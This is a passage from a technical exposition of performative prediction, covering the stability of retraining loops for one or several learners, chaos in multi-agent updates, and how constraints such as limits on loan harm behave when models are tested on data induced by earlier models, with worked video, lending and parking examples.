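An organization can usually calculate β and γ from its loss function, but it needs an experiment to learn how people respond. Suppose the platform raises its prediction from 2 to 2.1 minutes and keeps it there. Average viewing drops by 0.2 minutes in the next round, then by 0.1 and 0.05. Each drop is half the previous one, so κ = 0.5. The drops would add up to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 minutes, so b = −0.4/0.1 = −4. A random split between the old and new models would again remove the effect of outside drift.

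The estimates of b and κ do not have to be exact. Suppose the platform knows only that b is between −5 and −3 and κ is between 0.4 and 0.6. It can keep V = θ² + 0.05y², compute the lag as if b were −4, and check the four combinations of extreme values. With η = 0.02, V falls to at most 87% of its value each round in all four. The same bound holds for every combination in between, because the loop's coefficients are then weighted averages of those in the four extreme cases. It also holds if b and κ change from round to round, as long as the stable point does not move.

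### Finding safe starting points

When the response is nonlinear, an organization can approximate it near the stable point with a straight line and find a Lyapunov function for the resulting linear loop. Bof and colleagues prove that this function is also a Lyapunov function for the original loop, but perhaps only close to the stable point. The next step is to find how far from that point it remains valid.

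Suppose the response with b = −4 holds only for predictions between 1.8 and 2.2 minutes. If V = θ² + 0.05y² is below 0.04, the prediction must be within 0.2 minutes of the stable point, where this response holds. V then falls and stays below 0.04 in every later round, so every start with V below 0.04 is safe. If people have already adapted to the model, the platform can start with any prediction between 1.8 and 2.2 minutes. But if people still watch for 2 minutes, V equals 1.8θ², so the first prediction has to be within about 0.15 minutes of the stable point.

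V has to fall throughout the region where it is no higher than at the start. If it fell only at the starting point, the loop might then move to a place where V rises. In the earlier example with b = 1.2, full retraining, immediate responses and limited viewing time, the stable points are 0.8, 2 and 3.2 minutes. The squared distance from 3.2 falls for every start above 2 but rises just below 2. The largest interval centred on 3.2 that stays above 2 runs from 2 to 4.4, so this function proves convergence only for starts between those values. Retraining from a prediction of 5 also leads to 3.2, but proving it would require a different function.

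## Checking stability when several organizations retrain on the same population

A contraction ratio or a Lyapunov function proves that a loop settles if no other organization's model changes the data, but often one does. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of several banks that each predict defaults. If one bank tightens its approval threshold, more applicants may turn to the others, whose models then receive a different mix of applicants. When those banks retrain, they change the first bank's mix of applicants in turn.

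Retraining loops that are stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose several platforms carry the same video. Each predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes of viewing on the platform that makes the prediction and 0.3 minutes on every other platform, because people share what they watch. With a = 1 as before, a single platform settles at 2 minutes. Two platforms that start from the same prediction both follow θ′ = 1 + 0.8θ and settle at 5. With a third platform, the rule becomes θ′ = 1 + 1.1θ, and the predictions 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31 rise without limit. Each platform still uses the same method and would settle if the other two stopped retraining.

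### Joint equilibria and the aggregate condition

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to n learners. Let θᵢ now be the model of learner i, so that subscripts number learners instead of rounds. Each learner has its own loss ℓᵢ and its own data distribution Dᵢ, which depends on all the deployed models. The models form a joint equilibrium if, for every learner i,

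θᵢ = argmin over θ of E[ℓᵢ(z; θ)], with z ~ Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

Each model is then the best fit to the data that all the models together induce, so nobody's model changes when everyone retrains.

A joint equilibrium is the counterpart of a stable point, and a Nash equilibrium that of an optimal point. At a Nash equilibrium, each learner also accounts for how its own model affects its data, while treating the other models as fixed. For example, a ride-hailing company at a joint equilibrium sets the best price for the demand it observes, but at a Nash equilibrium it would also account for the customers that a higher price drives away. In the video example the two equilibria coincide, as the stable and optimal points do for a single platform. Narang and colleagues consider Nash equilibria more informative but harder to find.

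Their convergence condition combines the learners' contraction ratios. Let ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where εᵢ measures how far learner i's data move per unit of change in the whole list of models. If each loss depends on the other models only through the data, repeated retraining converges when

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1

The reason is that one retraining moves learner i's best model at most ρᵢ times as far as the whole list moved, and the squares of these distances add up. Farina and Perdomo point out that the condition gets harder to meet with every additional learner. If each ρᵢ is 0.5, three learners meet the condition but four do not. Their own guarantee for stable mixtures holds for any number of learners without such a condition.

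### The spectral radius test

The aggregate condition leaves out who influences whom. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, which appeared in October 2026, keep this information in a matrix Γ. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that the slope of learner i's average loss can change per unit of change in learner j's model. Then

Γᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ/γᵢ

is the furthest that a unit change by learner j can move learner i's best model. Retraining converges to a single joint equilibrium if the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. With one learner, this reduces to the single-learner theorem.

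The proof compares two runs of the same loop from different starting models. Let dⱼ be the distance between learner j's models in the two runs. After everyone retrains once, the distance for learner i is at most

Γᵢ₁d₁ + … + Γᵢₙdₙ

After t rounds, the distances between the two runs are at most Γᵗd, where d lists the initial distances. If the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, its powers shrink to zero and the two runs converge to each other. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that an equilibrium exists using the Perron–Frobenius theory of matrices without negative entries. The theory gives each learner a positive weight qᵢ such that the largest ratio dᵢ/qᵢ is multiplied by at most a fixed α < 1 in every round. Banach's theorem then implies that there is a unique equilibrium, and the weighted distance to it is a Lyapunov function for the joint loop.

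In one example, four learners form a ring, and each learner's data respond only to the previous learner's model, with a strength of 0.8. A change by one learner returns to it after four rounds, reduced to 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its original size. The spectral radius is 0.8, so retraining converges. But the aggregate condition fails, because every ρᵢ is also 0.8 and the aggregate measure is therefore 0.8 × √4 = 1.6.

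Suppose instead that every learner's data respond to each of the four models, including its own, with a strength of 0.4. Each ρᵢ is again 0.8. The aggregate measure is again 1.6, so it does not distinguish this group from the previous one. The spectral radius, however, is now also 1.6, and retraining diverges if all the effects are positive and linear.

The matrix test is still conservative, because Γ records only the size of each effect. Suppose the three platforms compete for viewers, so that each predicted minute takes 0.3 minutes away from each of the others instead of adding them. The spectral radius of Γ is still 1.1, but the actual response has eigenvalues of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.1, so retraining converges.

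The spectral radius also describes only the long run. In the earlier example of two videos, the errors grew before they shrank. Mahrous and Di Pietro found the same pattern in a simulation of 100 learners with one-way influence and a spectral radius of 0.5.

Sampling errors can build up too. If each retraining produces models within η of the exact best ones in the weighted distance, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. In the ring, where α is 0.8, errors of up to 0.1 minutes at each retraining can leave the models as much as 0.5 minutes from the equilibrium.

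### Models that train on each other's output

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, apply a similar test to generative models. Developers often train one model on text from another, as when the language model Orca was trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Here entry (i, j) of the matrix is model i's amplification factor times the share of its generated training data that comes from model j. The amplification factor rises with the ratio of generated to real data. A spectral radius below 1 guarantees convergence only from starting points close to the equilibrium, and the analysis assumes that an equilibrium exists.

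Wei and colleagues also show that closed paths of influence can cause instability. The spectral radius is at least as large as the geometric mean of the entries along any such path, called its "cycle gain". A model that trains on its own output forms a path of length one, so if its entry is above 1, the whole network fails the test, however little the other models influence each other.

### What the lower bound above 1 does and does not cover

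Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a spectral radius of 1 as a phase transition. The boundary is sharp for retraining itself because, if all effects are positive and linear, Γ can equal the matrix of the retraining loop. In that case, the loop converges from every starting point only if the spectral radius is below 1.

Their lower bound is meant to cover every learning method, not just retraining, but it applies only to specific systems and a limited number of rounds. For each radius 1 + e, with e between 0 and 1, they construct a system with a hidden sign, plus or minus, that the learners have to infer from noisy data. They prove that any learners lose at least a fixed amount per round on average, so the total loss grows at least linearly. The proof covers only on the order of 1/e rounds. With their constant, that is 50 rounds at a radius of 1.01 and one round at 1.5. Other systems with a radius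 above 1 may be easy to learn.

The loss also comes mainly from the noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/e so that the learners cannot work out the sign in the time allowed. With equally strong noise, the same calculation gives the same loss at a radius of 0.99, and even without feedback. The convergence theorem, by contrast, assumes that learners know their data distributions exactly. The two results therefore do not show that learning suddenly becomes harder when the radius passes 1.

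### From stability to chaos

In a linear loop, instability means growing errors or a cycle that never dies out. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that nonlinear updates can lead to chaos. In their model, n learners predict the same outcome from the same features, like hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading. Each model consists of nonnegative weights on the features that add up to 1. The outcome is

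y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ)·x + noise

where θ₀ is a fixed list of weights and λᵢ is the influence of learner i, such as a fund's capital. The minus signs make the predictions self-defeating. In each round, a learner multiplies every weight by exp(−η × slope), where the slope is that of its average loss with respect to the weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For fixed influences, Piliouras and Yu proved that the models converge to the stable point if all learners update slowly enough and at similar enough rates. Their proof uses a single potential function for all the learners, similar to the shared energy of a platform and its users. But for any fixed learning rate η, however small, chaos occurs once the total influence L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is large enough, so many slow learners together can cause the same instability as one fast learner.

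Chaos here, as Li and Yorke defined it, means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the sequences from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly move at least some fixed distance apart. The proof uses two features and learners with identical models and rates, and shows that some starting point repeats after exactly three rounds. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that this implies chaos and cycles of every length.

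In the simulations, the two features have variances of 3 and 7, the noise has a variance of 1, and θ₀ is zero. A single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes all the models:

p′ = p/(p + (1 − p)·exp(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20η(1 + L)

The stable point is 0.7. Close to it, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.21u, so nearby models approach it only if u is below about 9.5. With L = 14, this requires η to be below about 0.032. Piliouras and Yu show irregular behavior at η = 0.05, where the sequence from their starting point of 0.2 begins

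0.2, 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34

At the same η, eight learners that each have an influence of 1 can settle near 0.7, but with a ninth, retraining moves them away from the stable point.

The irregularity persisted when the learners estimated their slopes from samples. This matters because the theorem alone does not show that chaos is typical. An uncountable set of starting points can have zero total length, and a randomly chosen start would almost never fall in such a set.

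### What one organization can check

An organization can measure its own entry, Γᵢᵢ, by randomly splitting its users between two models, because both groups face the same rival models. In the example with three platforms, the result is 0.5. If it were 1 or more, the matrix test would fail whatever the other platforms did, because the spectral radius is never smaller than a diagonal entry. The test can still fail when the result is below 1.

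Here the other platforms' retraining acts like outside drift, so Hardt's ratio from three consecutive models does not measure the organization's own feedback. The models 0, 1 and 2.1 give a ratio of 1.1, but the organization's own feedback is 0.5. In this symmetric example, 1.1 happens to be the growth factor of the joint loop. When platforms differ, the early ratios may reflect neither the organization's own feedback nor the joint growth factor.

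Organizations can run a simple sufficient test for stability without seeing each other's models. If the entries in every row of Γ add up to less than 1, the spectral radius is also less than 1, because it cannot exceed the largest row sum. Each organization would check only its own row sum, meaning how far its best model can move if every model changes by up to one unit, and a regulator could collect the answers. The ring passes, with row sums of 0.8. One organization's answer is not enough, because the others' rows could still make the loop unstable.

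The other entries in the row are hard to measure. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that this is a causal question, since an outside shock may change a rival's model and the organization's own data at the same time. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) proposes a coarser measurement. A learner evaluates the slope of its loss at the same model on data from two rounds, then divides the change in slope by the total distance that all the models moved between those rounds. The other learners must therefore report how far their models moved. The largest ratio observed is only a lower bound on the true sensitivity. The learners then combine their results in an aggregate condition and, if it fails, add curvature to their losses.

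Zhang and colleagues derive confidence intervals for each round's models that account for errors carried over from earlier rounds. These intervals could help an organization tell real movement from sampling error, but they are valid only if the aggregate condition already holds.

Any organization can reduce its own row without knowing the entries by adding a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from a fixed reference model. This replaces γᵢ with γᵢ + λ and generally moves the equilibrium. How much it helps depends on the network. In a ring of four with a strength of 1.1 and γᵢ = 1, one learner can lower the spectral radius from 1.1 to 0.925 by setting λ = 1. In the group where everyone influences everyone with a strength of 0.4, the radius would still be 1.2 if one learner stopped retraining.

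## Whether a constraint passed at each retraining holds after deployment

Even if a retraining loop settles, the models it deploys along the way may be unacceptable. A bank may have to limit how many people receive loans they cannot repay, and a platform may have to limit how long people watch. Organizations usually test each new model on the latest data and deploy it only if it stays within the limit. But those data come from people who were responding to the old model.

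### Tested and realized values

Let H(v; u) be the constrained quantity for model v on the data induced by model u. When an organization replaces u with v, the test before deployment gives the tested value, H(v; u). Once people have responded to v, the quantity becomes H(v; v), the realized constraint value. Suppose that for any fixed model v, H changes by at most s per unit of change in the model that induced the data. Then

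H(v; v) ≤ H(v; u) + s‖v − u‖

The realized value therefore exceeds the tested value by at most the constraint's sensitivity, s, times the size of the update. If H is the probability of an event, s is at most the total-variation sensitivity L. If H is the average of a quantity that changes by at most K per unit of change in the data, s is at most Kε.

This explains the earlier video platform example, where the limit was 1.6 minutes. The update from θ = 1 to θ = 1.5 had size 0.5, and s = b = 0.5, so viewing could rise by up to 0.25 minutes above its tested value. It rose by the full 0.25 minutes.

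At a fixed point, retraining leaves the model unchanged, so the tested and realized values are equal, and a model that passes the test also meets the limit in use. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) uses this idea for chance constraints, which allow failure in at most a given share of cases. It defines a solution as the best decision among those that pass on the data the solution itself induces.

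If the video platform enforced its test, it would never reach its stable point, which breaks the limit. Once it has deployed 1.5, the latest data are already over the limit, and no new model can change those data. Every candidate therefore fails the test, and retraining has to stop.

### A lending threshold that passes its tests

Suppose a bank lends to applicants whose score is at least a threshold between 0 and 1. Harm is the share of all applicants who receive a loan that they cannot repay. A higher threshold lowers harm, but it also leads people to inflate their scores without becoming better able to repay. If people have adapted to threshold u and the bank applies threshold v, harm is

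H(v; u) = 0.5 − v + ku

where k measures how strongly people react. The limit is 0.1, and the first threshold is 0. The bank wants to lend to as many people as possible, so it always picks the lowest threshold that passes, which is 0.4 + ku.

| k | Retraining | Old threshold | New threshold | Tested harm | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
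| 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.676 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.88 | none passes | – | – |

With k = 0.5, every model passes the check at retraining but breaks the limit after deployment. The excess is exactly half the update and halves each time, so harm falls towards 0.1 as the threshold approaches 0.8. If the bank stops retraining after the second round, the threshold stays at 0.6 and harm stays at 0.2. This threshold is not a fixed point, because retraining would change it.

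With k = 1.2, realized harm at threshold v is 0.5 + 0.2v. Stricter thresholds therefore increase harm, and none meets the limit once people have responded. The first two retrainings still pass the test, but at the third, even a threshold of 1 has a tested harm of 0.556.

Zhu and Han's proof that a solution exists rules this case out by assuming that, for every possible model, at least one decision passes on the data that model induces. Their convergence proof makes the stronger assumption that a single fallback decision passes by some margin, whichever model came before it. With k = 0.5, a threshold of 1 qualifies, since its tested harm is never above 0. Such a fallback also passes on its own data, so the bank could deploy it and meet the limit from the first day, but it would then lend to almost nobody.

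*Flexible Optimization for Cyber-Physical and Human Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) describes a similar choice for an office building where an algorithm decides how far each group of workers can adjust its thermostat. A robust version keeps the building within its limits whatever people choose, but may restrict them more than necessary. A version that learns from their choices is less restrictive, but it meets the limits only in the long run, and people have to keep readjusting their thermostats while it learns. Adding a safety margin to the test at each retraining is a compromise between the two.

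### When a limit holds only on average

A stricter old threshold can also reduce harm, for instance because risky applicants go to other lenders. Suppose harm is now 1 − v − u, where v is the new threshold and u is the old one, the limit is 0.2, and the first threshold is 0.3. The lowest threshold that passes is 0.8 − u, so the bank moves to 0.5, then back to 0.3, and keeps alternating. Tested harm is always 0.2, but realized harm is 1 − 2v, which alternates between 0 and 0.4.

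The average is exactly 0.2 because harm is the sum of a term that depends on v and a term that depends on u. Each deployment replaces the old threshold's effect on people with the new one's. Over a full cycle, each threshold is introduced once and replaced once, so these changes cancel out.

The cancellation fails if the two thresholds interact. Suppose the bank approves a share 1 − v of applicants, and a share 1 − u of those it approves cannot repay. Harm is then (1 − v)(1 − u). Starting from a threshold of 0.3, the bank moves to about 0.71 and back again, and harm is 0.2 in every test. Realized harm alternates between 0.08 and 0.49, averaging 0.29. An organization that cycles between thresholds therefore cannot count on meeting its limit even on average.

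Even when the constraint holds on average across rounds, that does not help the people who apply in a bad round. The stable mixtures of Farina and Perdomo have the same weakness.

A threshold of 0.4 would keep harm at 0.2 permanently, and the bank could reach it from 0.3 by moving only halfway to the new fit. But on the data from 0.3, a threshold of 0.4 has a tested harm of 0.3, so the bank would reject it. A half step from 0.5 also ends at 0.4, but on the data from 0.5 the tested harm is 0.1, so the bank would accept it. Testing on old data can therefore lead the bank to reject a model that would meet the limit in use, or to approve one that would not.

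### Repeated constrained minimization

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, worked out when such a loop settles. They consider linear constraints of the form Gθ ≤ E[w], where G is a fixed matrix with one row per constraint. The limits w are random, and their distribution D_g(θ) depends on the deployed model. A constrained equilibrium θₛ is the best permitted model when the data for both the loss and the limits come from θₛ itself:

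θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)] subject to Gθ ≤ E[w], with z ~ D(θₛ) and w ~ D_g(θₛ)

Repeated constrained minimization solves this problem at each retraining with the data from the previous model, as the bank does. Let ε_g be the sensitivity of D_g and λ the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ. Wang and colleagues proved that there is exactly one constrained equilibrium, and that the models converge to it at a linear rate, if

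εβ/γ + ε_g·√(β/(γλ)) < 1

The first term is the usual contraction ratio. The second bounds how far a change in the limits can move the best permitted model. The square root is the furthest the best permitted model can move when the limits change by one unit. The theorem assumes that no constraint's row in G is a combination of the others.

The bank's problem fits this form. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes is the same as minimizing ½v² subject to v ≥ 0.4 + ku. The loss does not depend on data, so the first term is zero. The square root is 1 and ε_g is k, so the condition is k < 1. With harm 1 − v − u, the second term is exactly 1, and the loop cycles.

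Wang and colleagues give a simpler example to show that the condition cannot be weakened when only the limits respond. The loss is x² and the constraint is x ≥ cu, where u is the previous decision and c is positive. From any positive start, each retraining multiplies the decision by c, so it shrinks to zero only if c is below 1. The condition also cannot be weakened when only the loss responds, as in the original theory, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether it can be weakened when both respond.

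With one parameter and one constraint, repeated retraining converges if the deployed model's effect on the best fit and its effect on the constraint's limit would each shrink distances between models on their own. Each new model is either the unconstrained best fit or the value at the limit, so the two effects never add up within a round.

A constrained equilibrium meets its limits in use, but it may do so at a higher cost than necessary. Suppose the bank can also audit applications, which people cannot game. With an audit level w, harm is 0.5 − v − w + 0.5u, and the cost to minimize is ½v² + ½w². The threshold and the audits look equally effective on past data, so the equilibrium sets both to 0.267, at a cost of 0.071. But in the long run, people undo half the effect of the threshold. A bank that accounted for this would meet the same limit at a cost of 0.064, with a threshold of 0.16 and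 an audit level of 0.32.

This second solution is a constrained optimal point, which minimizes the loss when the organization accounts for the model's effect on both the loss and the constraints. Wang and colleagues bound the distance between the two kinds of points. The bound shrinks to zero as both sensitivities do, and it grows when meeting the constraints adds more to the loss.

### Market and parking simulations

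In their first simulation, Wang and colleagues chose prices for two goods to maximize sales revenue. The price of the first good affected both its demand and its production cost, and prices had to cover average costs plus a margin. When demand and cost were both only slightly sensitive to that price, the prices reached the equilibrium within a few rounds. In a run with both sensitivities set to 0.7, the equilibrium was close to the optimal point. When either sensitivity was large, the prices did not converge.

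The second simulation uses 10,224 records from the same San Francisco parking pilot that Ray and colleagues studied. It adjusts the price around $3 per hour to keep occupancy near 70% and earn revenue. The constraint caps average parking time at 5 + 0.5x, where x is the price change in dollars. The simulation assumes that each dollar increase in price shortens parking time by a fixed amount, ε. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged when ε was too large.

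With the chosen values, the condition is about 2.06ε < 1, and the constraint contributes 2ε of the left side. If the constraint determines the price, a price increase shortens parking, so the next test allows a price cut, which lengthens parking again. The loop overshoots in the same way as the bank with harm 1 − v − u. The occupancy data are real, but the simulation assumes how drivers change their parking time in response to price, so it does not show how close actual parking prices came to this limit.

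### Methods that approach the constraint gradually

Solving the constrained problem exactly at each retraining can take a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues also propose repeated dual ascent, which adds a weighted penalty for breaking the constraint. In each round, the method minimizes the loss plus the weight times the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. It then raises the weight if the model is still over the limit and lowers it if the model is under. In both simulations, this method also converged when the sensitivities were small, though often more slowly than exact minimization.

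The step size η determines how fast the price changes. In ordinary dual ascent, smaller steps are always safe. But if the data in the loss respond to the model, the convergence theorem covers only step sizes between two positive limits. Wang and colleagues explain that with very small steps, the price may adjust too slowly as the right price for the current data changes. If only the data in the constraint respond, the lower limit disappears.

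The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. In the running example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, suppose the platform caps its prediction at 1.6. Near the solution, dual ascent then converges for any step size between 0 and 1.5. A very small step slows convergence here but does not prevent it.

During retraining, dual ascent can deploy models that fail even the test on old data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization*, propose avoiding this by taking one gradient step each round and then moving to the nearest model that passes on the latest data. Dual ascent failed this test in most rounds of the market simulation and in the first 20 rounds of the parking simulation, while the new method never failed it in either.

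The 2025 paper describes this as feasibility throughout the optimization, but it reports the tested value, which compares each new decision with the limits induced by the previous one. By that measure, the bank with k = 0.5 also meets the limit at every retraining, although its harm after the first deployment is three times the limit.

The theorem for projected gradient descent also excludes very small steps if the constraint responds to the model. According to Wang and colleagues, the permitted region may move further than the gradient step does and push the model in the wrong direction. Again, this does not happen in every loop. For the bank with k = 0.2, the theorem requires a step size between about 0.35 and 1.25. But if the bank starts at 0, the thresholds are 0.4, 0.48, 0.496 and so on for any step size up to 1, because the gradient step always lowers the threshold and the bank then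 has to raise it to the lowest value that passes.

### Fixed points that miss the limit slightly

Some methods change the problem to meet a technical requirement, and as a result even their fixed point breaks the limit. Penalizing violations with an adjustable weight creates a saddle point problem, in which the model is chosen to minimize a function and the penalty weight to maximize it. *Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood and Dall'Anese, 2022) extends the theory of repeated retraining to such problems. It shows that an equilibrium exists if the function is convex in the model and concave in the weight, and people's response is continuous. But its convergence results require strong curvature in both the model and the weight, and the function is only linear in the weight.

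The standard fix, which Simonetto recommends, is to subtract ½μλ² from the Lagrangian, where μ is small and λ is now the Lagrange multiplier. At the fixed point, a constraint with a positive multiplier is then violated by μλ. For the bank with k = 0.5 and μ = 0.02, the threshold settles at 0.769 instead of 0.8, and harm at 0.115 instead of 0.1.

Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, use this fix in a setting where the objective and the limits also change for outside reasons. They prove a bound on their method's average distance from the moving equilibrium. Choosing the step size means trading off noise against lag, as Cutler and colleagues found for drifting stable points. Errors in measuring the system's output add to the bound, and smaller steps don't remove that part.

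Lauand and Dall'Anese simulate a power network with three solar installations and three large consumers whose power use depends on a price incentive. The network's total power must follow a changing target. Over 10,000 rounds, the method followed the equilibrium with a bounded error. They report this error and the cost, but not how often the network violated its power limits, which a grid operator would need to know.

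### Tests on data that lag behind the model

The bound on the excess assumes that the test data show people's full response to the old model. If people are still adapting, the excess can be large even when the update is small. Suppose k = 0.5 and people complete only 5% of their adjustment between retrainings. After the bank deploys 0.4, they behave at the next retraining as if the threshold had been 0.02. The lowest threshold that passes is now 0.41, an update of 0.01. Realized harm would be at most 0.105 under the bound. But if the bank keeps this threshold, harm eventually rises to 0.295.

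The bound is still correct if it uses the distance between the new model and the one that people's current behavior reflects. Here that distance is 0.39, and half of it is 0.195, which equals the excess.

Pooling old data causes a similar problem. If the bank tests each threshold on equal amounts of data from all its past models, the data look as if people respond to the average past threshold. With k = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, the next four thresholds are 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.58. They still approach 0.8, where the limit holds, but slowly. Harm falls below 0.11 after about 510 retrainings, compared with six when the bank uses only the latest data. Pooling helps loops that overshoot, but here it keeps the bank over its limit for much longer.

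### Sampling error in the test

A finite sample adds error to the tested value. If tested harm is 0.1 and the bank has data on 900 applicants, the typical error is 0.01. The bank picks the lowest threshold that passes on the sample, so even after the loop has settled, true harm will exceed the limit about half the time.

Zhu and Han use a stricter test, known as the scenario approach. The organization draws N cases from the latest data and accepts only decisions that satisfy the requirement in every one of them. For convex problems with d parameters, the chosen decision violates the requirement in more than a share δ of all cases with probability at most

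Σ C(N, i)·δⁱ(1 − δ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from N. To be 99% sure that violations stay below 10%, the organization needs 44 cases for one parameter and 64 for two. This guarantee covers only the population that the cases came from, which was responding to the old model. It says nothing about the realized value.

The risk of a bad sample also builds up over repeated retraining. If the risk is 1% at each retraining, the risk of at least one bad sample in 50 retrainings can be as high as 39%. Zhu and Han let the sample grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds and prove that the decisions then converge to the solution. Their proof assumes that the decision based on a sample approaches the exact one as the sample grows, which is doubtful for a fixed tolerance. The decision must satisfy the constraint in every sampled case, so a larger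 sample makes it stricter. With a very large sample, it would have to avoid violations almost entirely, even if the tolerance were 10%.

### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. The missing outcomes don't affect the test when the bank raises its threshold, because everyone above the new threshold was also above the old one. When the bank lowers its threshold, it has no outcomes for the people it would newly approve.

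With harm 1 − v − u and an old threshold of 0.5, there is no harm among current borrowers. If the bank counted only the defaults in its records, every lower threshold would seem just as harmless. The bank would therefore lower the threshold to 0, and realized harm would be 1, meaning every applicant would receive a loan they cannot repay.

Missing outcomes can also distort the fit itself, even if people don't respond to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which everyone has a positive outcome. A feature x is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest. The model predicts a positive outcome with a probability that rises with θx, where θ lies between 0 and B. On the full data, the best fit is θ = 0, because raising θ lowers the predicted probability for the 90%. But any positive θ approves only people with x = 1,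 and on their data alone the best fit is θ = B, the furthest possible value from 0.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose bounding the probability that each rejected person would have repaid, then assuming nearly the worst about the missing outcomes within those bounds. If every update made this way stays within a distance κ of the update on complete data, and the contraction ratio ρ is below 1, the models end up within κ/(1 − ρ) of the stable point, though they may not settle on a single model.

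A bank can derive the bounds from similar people whose outcomes it knows. In the lending simulation, the probability of repayment changes by at most 0.15 per unit of difference in applicants' features. If an approved applicant repays with probability 0.6, a rejected one who is one unit away must repay with a probability between 0.45 and 0.75. But a bank can't learn the 0.15 limit from its approved applicants alone, and would have to approve some people at random to estimate it.

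In that simulation, with 400 retrainings on 100,000 applicants each, this method came closer than the alternatives to the stable model that complete data would have produced. Training only on approved applicants did worse, and adding data from earlier deployments made almost no difference. The simulated lender also had a penalty for unequal approval rates between two groups. A lender can test that kind of rule without repayment data, because it knows whom it approves.

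A rule that depends on outcomes is harder to enforce. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, study a rule that requires the bank to approve, in both groups, about the same share of the people who would not repay. They warn that a model can satisfy this rule on the data the bank has gathered and badly violate it in the whole population. Their algorithm therefore begins by approving everyone, which satisfies the rule exactly and reveals every outcome. It then enforces the rule with some slack for sampling error, and with high probability this looser rule holds in every round.

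Reducing the slack allows more mistakes. Over T rounds, the slack can shrink like T^(−α), for α between ¼ and ½, while the number of extra mistakes compared with the best model that obeys the original rule grows like T^(2α). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, a slack of 0.1 corresponds to about 100 extra mistakes. A slack of 0.01 allows about 10,000, which is no better than never learning.

The guarantee assumes that the population does not respond to the model. If the population does respond, the guarantee would cover only the tested value. Starting by approving everyone also works only for some constraints. It treats both groups equally, but for the bank with harm 0.5 − v + ku it sets the threshold to 0, where harm is five times the limit.

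## Calibrating a model so that its constraint holds at every deployment

A bank that has to limit harm can start with a threshold so strict that harm is certain to be low, instead of approving everyone. This is enough to keep the bank with harm 0.5 − v + 0.5u within its limit of 0.1. If it starts at 1 instead of 0 and always picks the lowest threshold that passes, it moves to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. Realized harm stays below the limit, at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, because each cut in the threshold gives applicants less reason to inflate their scores.

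A safe start is not enough if a looser threshold attracts riskier people. Suppose risky applicants avoid a strict bank and come back when it relaxes, so that harm is

H(v; u) = 1.5 − v − 0.5u

where v is the new threshold and u the one people have adapted to. At a threshold of 1, harm is zero. On the data from that threshold, the tested harm of v is 1 − v, so the lowest threshold that passes is 0.9. Once people have responded to it, harm is 0.15.

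### Loosening a threshold with two safety margins

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, add two margins to the test. A bank at threshold u may move to a lower threshold v only if

measured harm of v + c + τ(u − v) ≤ limit

The sampling margin c covers the error from a finite sample. The step margin τ(u − v) covers people's response and grows with the size of the step. The bank chooses τ, which must be at least the constraint's sensitivity s.

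In the example, s is 0.5. With τ = 0.6 and no sampling error, the bank moves its threshold from 1 to 0.9375, and harm after people respond is 0.094. The next threshold is 0.9336, with harm of 0.0996, and later thresholds approach 0.9333, where harm is exactly 0.1.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Deploy a threshold at which nobody can cause a loss, such as one that approves no applications automatically.
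2. Collect n observations from people who have responded to the current threshold.
3. Find the lowest threshold that passes with both margins. If it is not below the current one, keep the current one.
4. Deploy the result. Stop if the threshold fell by no more than a set minimum, and otherwise return to step 2.

The guarantee follows from adding two error bounds. Realized harm exceeds true tested harm by at most s(u − v), and true tested harm exceeds measured harm by at most c, unless the sample is unusually bad. Realized harm is therefore at most the limit minus (τ − s)(u − v), which is within the limit whenever τ is at least s.

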